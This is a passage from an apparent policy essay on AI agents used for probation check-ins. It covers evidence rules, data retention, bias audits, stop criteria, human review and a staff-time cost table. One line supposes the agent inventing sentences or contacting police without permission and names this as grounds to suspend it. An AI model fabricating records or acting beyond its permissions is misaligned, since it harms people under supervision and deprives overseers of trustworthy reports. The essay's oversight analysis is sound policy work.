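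These four rules would stop a jail from searching calls for evidence to fight lawsuits, as officials in Calhoun County did. They wouldn't necessarily protect the man who told an AI agent about a beer with his cousin. If the agent's stated purpose is to check whether people are following their conditions, the agency can use his answer against him without breaking any of them.

Adler and colleagues at the Center for Justice Innovation propose a moratorium that would protect him better, because it covers any use of AI that affects liberty. They also want agencies to test AI before using it anywhere in criminal justice, even for low-stakes work. To test a language model, they suggest collecting real questions from case management and pairing them with ideal answers. The agency could repeat the test later to see whether the model's performance had declined.

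That would test a coach's advice well, but it would be a poorer test of whether an agent understands people. To find out whether an agent misreads "I'm done with all that", testers would need recordings of speakers who had confirmed what they meant. The Center for Justice Innovation's more recent brief emphasises whether people can question what a chatbot tells them, but for people on probation, being able to question what it tells their officers matters at least as much.

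The two proposals complement each other, because EPIC mostly limits what happens to the data and Adler and colleagues limit which decisions AI can affect. Both recognise that written standards may change little by themselves. EPIC warns that audits without consequences can become a box-checking exercise, and Adler and colleagues want a standards body with real power or influence. EPIC's demand for the chatbot's "decision-tree logic" is outdated because it only suits scripted chatbots. A language model has no decision tree for an agency to publish, so outsiders would need test results and records of its conversations instead.

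### Evidence before punishment

The most valuable safeguard would be a rule that staff can't punish anyone based only on what the agent reports. A similar rule for tags would have kept Cody McCormick out of jail in Wisconsin when his tag lost its signal. The rule would also protect the man at the bus stop if the agent wrongly reported that he planned to stop checking in.

The supporting evidence has to be independent. An electronic tag record, a drug test or a witness could be enough. A second AI model wouldn't be enough, because it could share the first one's bias. An admission that the agent drew out with a leading question wouldn't be enough either.

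Some people who had broken a condition would go unpunished. That is easier to accept when someone admits to drinking a beer than when a man tells the agent he has been to his victim's house. Staff could still check his tag record and warn the victim, because the rule limits only punishment. A bigger risk is that officers would start looking for evidence to support every alert, for example by ordering an alcohol test whenever someone mentioned a drink. The agency might then find more violations without reducing crime, as happened in the RAND experiments. It would need to limit such follow-up to serious matters.

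Access to the original recording protects against a bad summary, such as one that turns "done with all that" into "done with everything". The person should also get the agent's side of the conversation, which investigators allegedly did not receive in the Brazilian farmer's case.

But keeping recordings for hearings conflicts with deleting them quickly for privacy. If an agency deletes recordings after 30 days and a hearing takes place after 60, the best evidence will be gone. The agency could keep any recording that triggered an alert until the case ends, but sometimes the useful recording is one that nobody flagged. The man in San Francisco who gave a week's notice of his move needed proof of a call that had triggered no alert.

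People could also save their own copies. That would be dangerous for a woman whose partner goes through her phone, so she should be able to leave her copy with the agency or her lawyer.

### A person to talk to instead

The option of dealing with a person instead of the agent would help people whose words it keeps misinterpreting and people who can't use it, such as the man in San Francisco who had nowhere to charge his phone. Knight warns that people in the justice system are at significant risk of digital exclusion.

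The alternative to the software has to be realistic. A meeting with an officer doesn't qualify if it is two bus rides away during working hours. EPIC argues similarly that a choice between an instant answer from a court chatbot and an hours-long wait "is no choice at all". If almost nobody chooses the officer, the agency should find out why before concluding that people prefer the software. It should also make sure that officers don't treat choosing a meeting as a sign of having something to hide.

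Separating coaching from enforcement would let the woman who had been drinking ask for help when her former partner turned up. A promise on the screen isn't enough to separate them. The system would have to block officers from seeing the coach's records, including when people used it, because an officer could infer a good deal from a month of 3 a.m. messages to an addiction coach without reading any of them.

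Even then, the agency couldn't promise complete privacy. A court might order it to hand over the conversations, and the legal privilege for conversations with psychotherapists doesn't extend to chatbots. Only legislation could reliably prevent such orders. Until it exists, the coach should tell people about the risk and store as little data as possible.

### Limits on keeping and reusing conversations

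The Council of Europe recommends that agencies keep identifiable data no longer than their original purpose strictly requires, and process them only for that purpose. A rule like this would have prevented Suffolk County from looking for benefit fraud in phone calls collected for jail security, but only if the county had defined that purpose narrowly. If an agency records check-ins for "public safety", almost any police search will fit that purpose.

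A better purpose would be something like "to find out whether people on this caseload need help or have missed a requirement". That would rule out using the recordings to build voice profiles, train a commercial product or help a detective find the man's brother. The agency would have to put the same limits in its contract with the supplier and check that the supplier had deleted the data. The limits have to be in place before anyone trains a model on the recordings.

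Police should be able to get a recording without a court order in an emergency, such as when a detective believes it would help find a kidnapped child. Requiring a court order for other police requests would let a judge decide whether the reason was good enough, although a judge who approved every request would provide little protection.

### Finding errors and stopping the system

In the earlier example, the software wrongly flagged 32% of some people's check-ins and 2% of everyone else's. An audit by group would easily find a gap that large, but only if the agency knew which people to group together. The agency may record ethnicity but not dialect, and ethnicity is an imperfect substitute because many Black people don't speak African American English in a check-in.

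Smaller gaps are much harder to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alert rates of 5% and 7%, auditors would need about 2,200 harmless check-ins from each group. They would need more in practice, because the same person's check-ins tend to produce the same errors. The audit also requires sensitive data such as ethnicity. The European Union now lets organisations that use high-risk AI process such data to look for bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

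Counting each person's false alerts would often work faster. Suppose staff moved anyone with three false alerts to human check-ins while investigating the problem. The worst-served people in the example would reach three in about nine or ten weeks, while the others would average one a year. The agency wouldn't need to know anyone's ethnicity or dialect.

Missed danger is harder to find than false alerts. In the example with 10,000 check-ins, the agent missed ten real concerns among the 9,415 check-ins it didn't flag. If staff listened to a random 2% of these unflagged check-ins, or 188, they would find one missed concern about every five months. The sample would still help staff compare summaries with recordings. To find missed danger, they should also test the agent on recordings whose meaning is already known and review past check-ins after someone overdoses or hurts someone.

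The agency should publish the numbers of violation reports, days in custody and arrests for new crimes, both for people who use the agent and for similar people who don't. Audits of accuracy can't show whether using the agent leads to more people going to prison. A rise in violations as large as the one in the RAND experiments would be obvious in these figures. Wisconsin couldn't have published such figures for its tags in 2013, because it didn't track how often alerts led to jail. The figures should include days in custody because an agency could otherwise report fewer revocations while using more short jail stays.

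The agency should also decide in advance when to stop, because publishing figures doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. Suppose 8% of similar people under ordinary supervision go into custody each year. The agency would then expect about 80 of every 1,000 people using the agent to go into custody in a year. Chance alone would produce 100 or more only about 1% of the time, so the agency could agree to suspend the agent's reports if the number reached 100, unless arrests for new crimes had fallen substantially. It should stop sooner if it found the agent inventing sentences or contacting the police without permission.

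Someone outside the project should decide whether to keep the agent running, because the supplier and the managers who bought it have reasons not to stop it. The agency also needs enough officers to take over the agent's work. If the agency has already cut staff because it expected savings, it may have nobody to hold the meetings and may therefore keep the agent despite poor results. Even then, it could turn off the reports and keep the reminders, which are supported by much better evidence.

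### When human review is real

Human review should be timely, meaningful and competent, according to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK. An officer who has to clear 60 alerts in a morning can't review them that way. If each alert takes 20 minutes, the agency should assign an officer no more than about 20 in a full working day. When there are more, it can add staff or raise the threshold for minor concerns, but it shouldn't shorten the reviews.

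Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the software. The agency should promise in writing to support reasonable decisions that turn out badly, to ease reviewers' fear of blame. It should also require as much paperwork for accepting an alert as for rejecting one, because a tired officer has an incentive to agree with the software if only rejections need a written explanation. The original Virginia bill would have required reasons either way.

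Those records would let the agency measure how often reviewers override the agent. In the example, 495 of the 585 alerts were false, so good reviewers should reject about 85% of alerts. If they rejected only 5%, they would be approving alerts without checking them.

A rejection rate of 85% wouldn't prove that officers were reviewing alerts well. An officer who rejected 85% of alerts at random would have the expected rejection rate but act on only about 14 of the 90 real concerns. The agency therefore has to measure whether officers reject the right alerts. It could mix in old cases whose outcomes it knows, clearly separate them from live cases once the officer has answered, and count both the false alerts she accepts and the real ones she dismisses.

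If the officer reads the agent's label, such as "possible suicidal ideation", before she listens to the man, she may hear what she expects. She could instead listen first and write down what she thinks he meant before seeing the label. This would be practical for alerts that could lead to custody, but it would slow down urgent ones, where calling the man immediately is better than carefully reviewing what he said.

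### Whether safeguards cancel the savings

An agency might object that this checking would use up the time the agent was supposed to save. The objection deserves consideration, since a heavier compliance burden was one of the EU's reasons for postponing its rules. A rough calculation suggests that the safeguards would use up only some of that time.

Suppose 2,300 people each have a half-hour meeting every month, and the agency replaces half the meetings with weekly conversations with an AI agent. The number of alerts comes from the earlier example.

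| | Staff hours a month |
|---|---|
| Time saved by halving meetings | 575 |
| Checking 585 alerts | −195 |
| Listening to 2% of the other check-ins | −63 |
| Reviewing 40 test cases | −13 |
| Letting 10% of people keep all their meetings | −38 |
| Time left | 266 |

The last three items, the safeguards, take up 114 of the 380 hours the agency would otherwise save, or 30%. These figures leave out the software, outside auditors, and hearings at which people contest the agent's reports, so the real saving would be smaller. The Council of Europe recommends that agencies include the cost of evaluation in their initial funding.

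If an agent saves money only when nobody checks its mistakes, the people under supervision bear the consequences in lost jobs and days in jail. The agency or another public body also has to pay for the unnecessary custody.

If people filled in a fixed questionnaire once a month instead of using the agent, and an officer spent five minutes reading each one, the agency would save about 345 hours, even with 10% of people keeping all their meetings. That is more than the agent saves with its safeguards, and slightly more than it would save without the audit sample and the test cases. A questionnaire also needs less oversight because nobody has to check how a machine interpreted the answers.

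Weekly contact with the agent might reveal a lost job or a relapse sooner. An agency could reasonably pay for that if a trial showed that earlier notice led to help and not just to more violations. But the agency should then justify the agent as a way to keep closer contact with people, not as a way to save officers' time.
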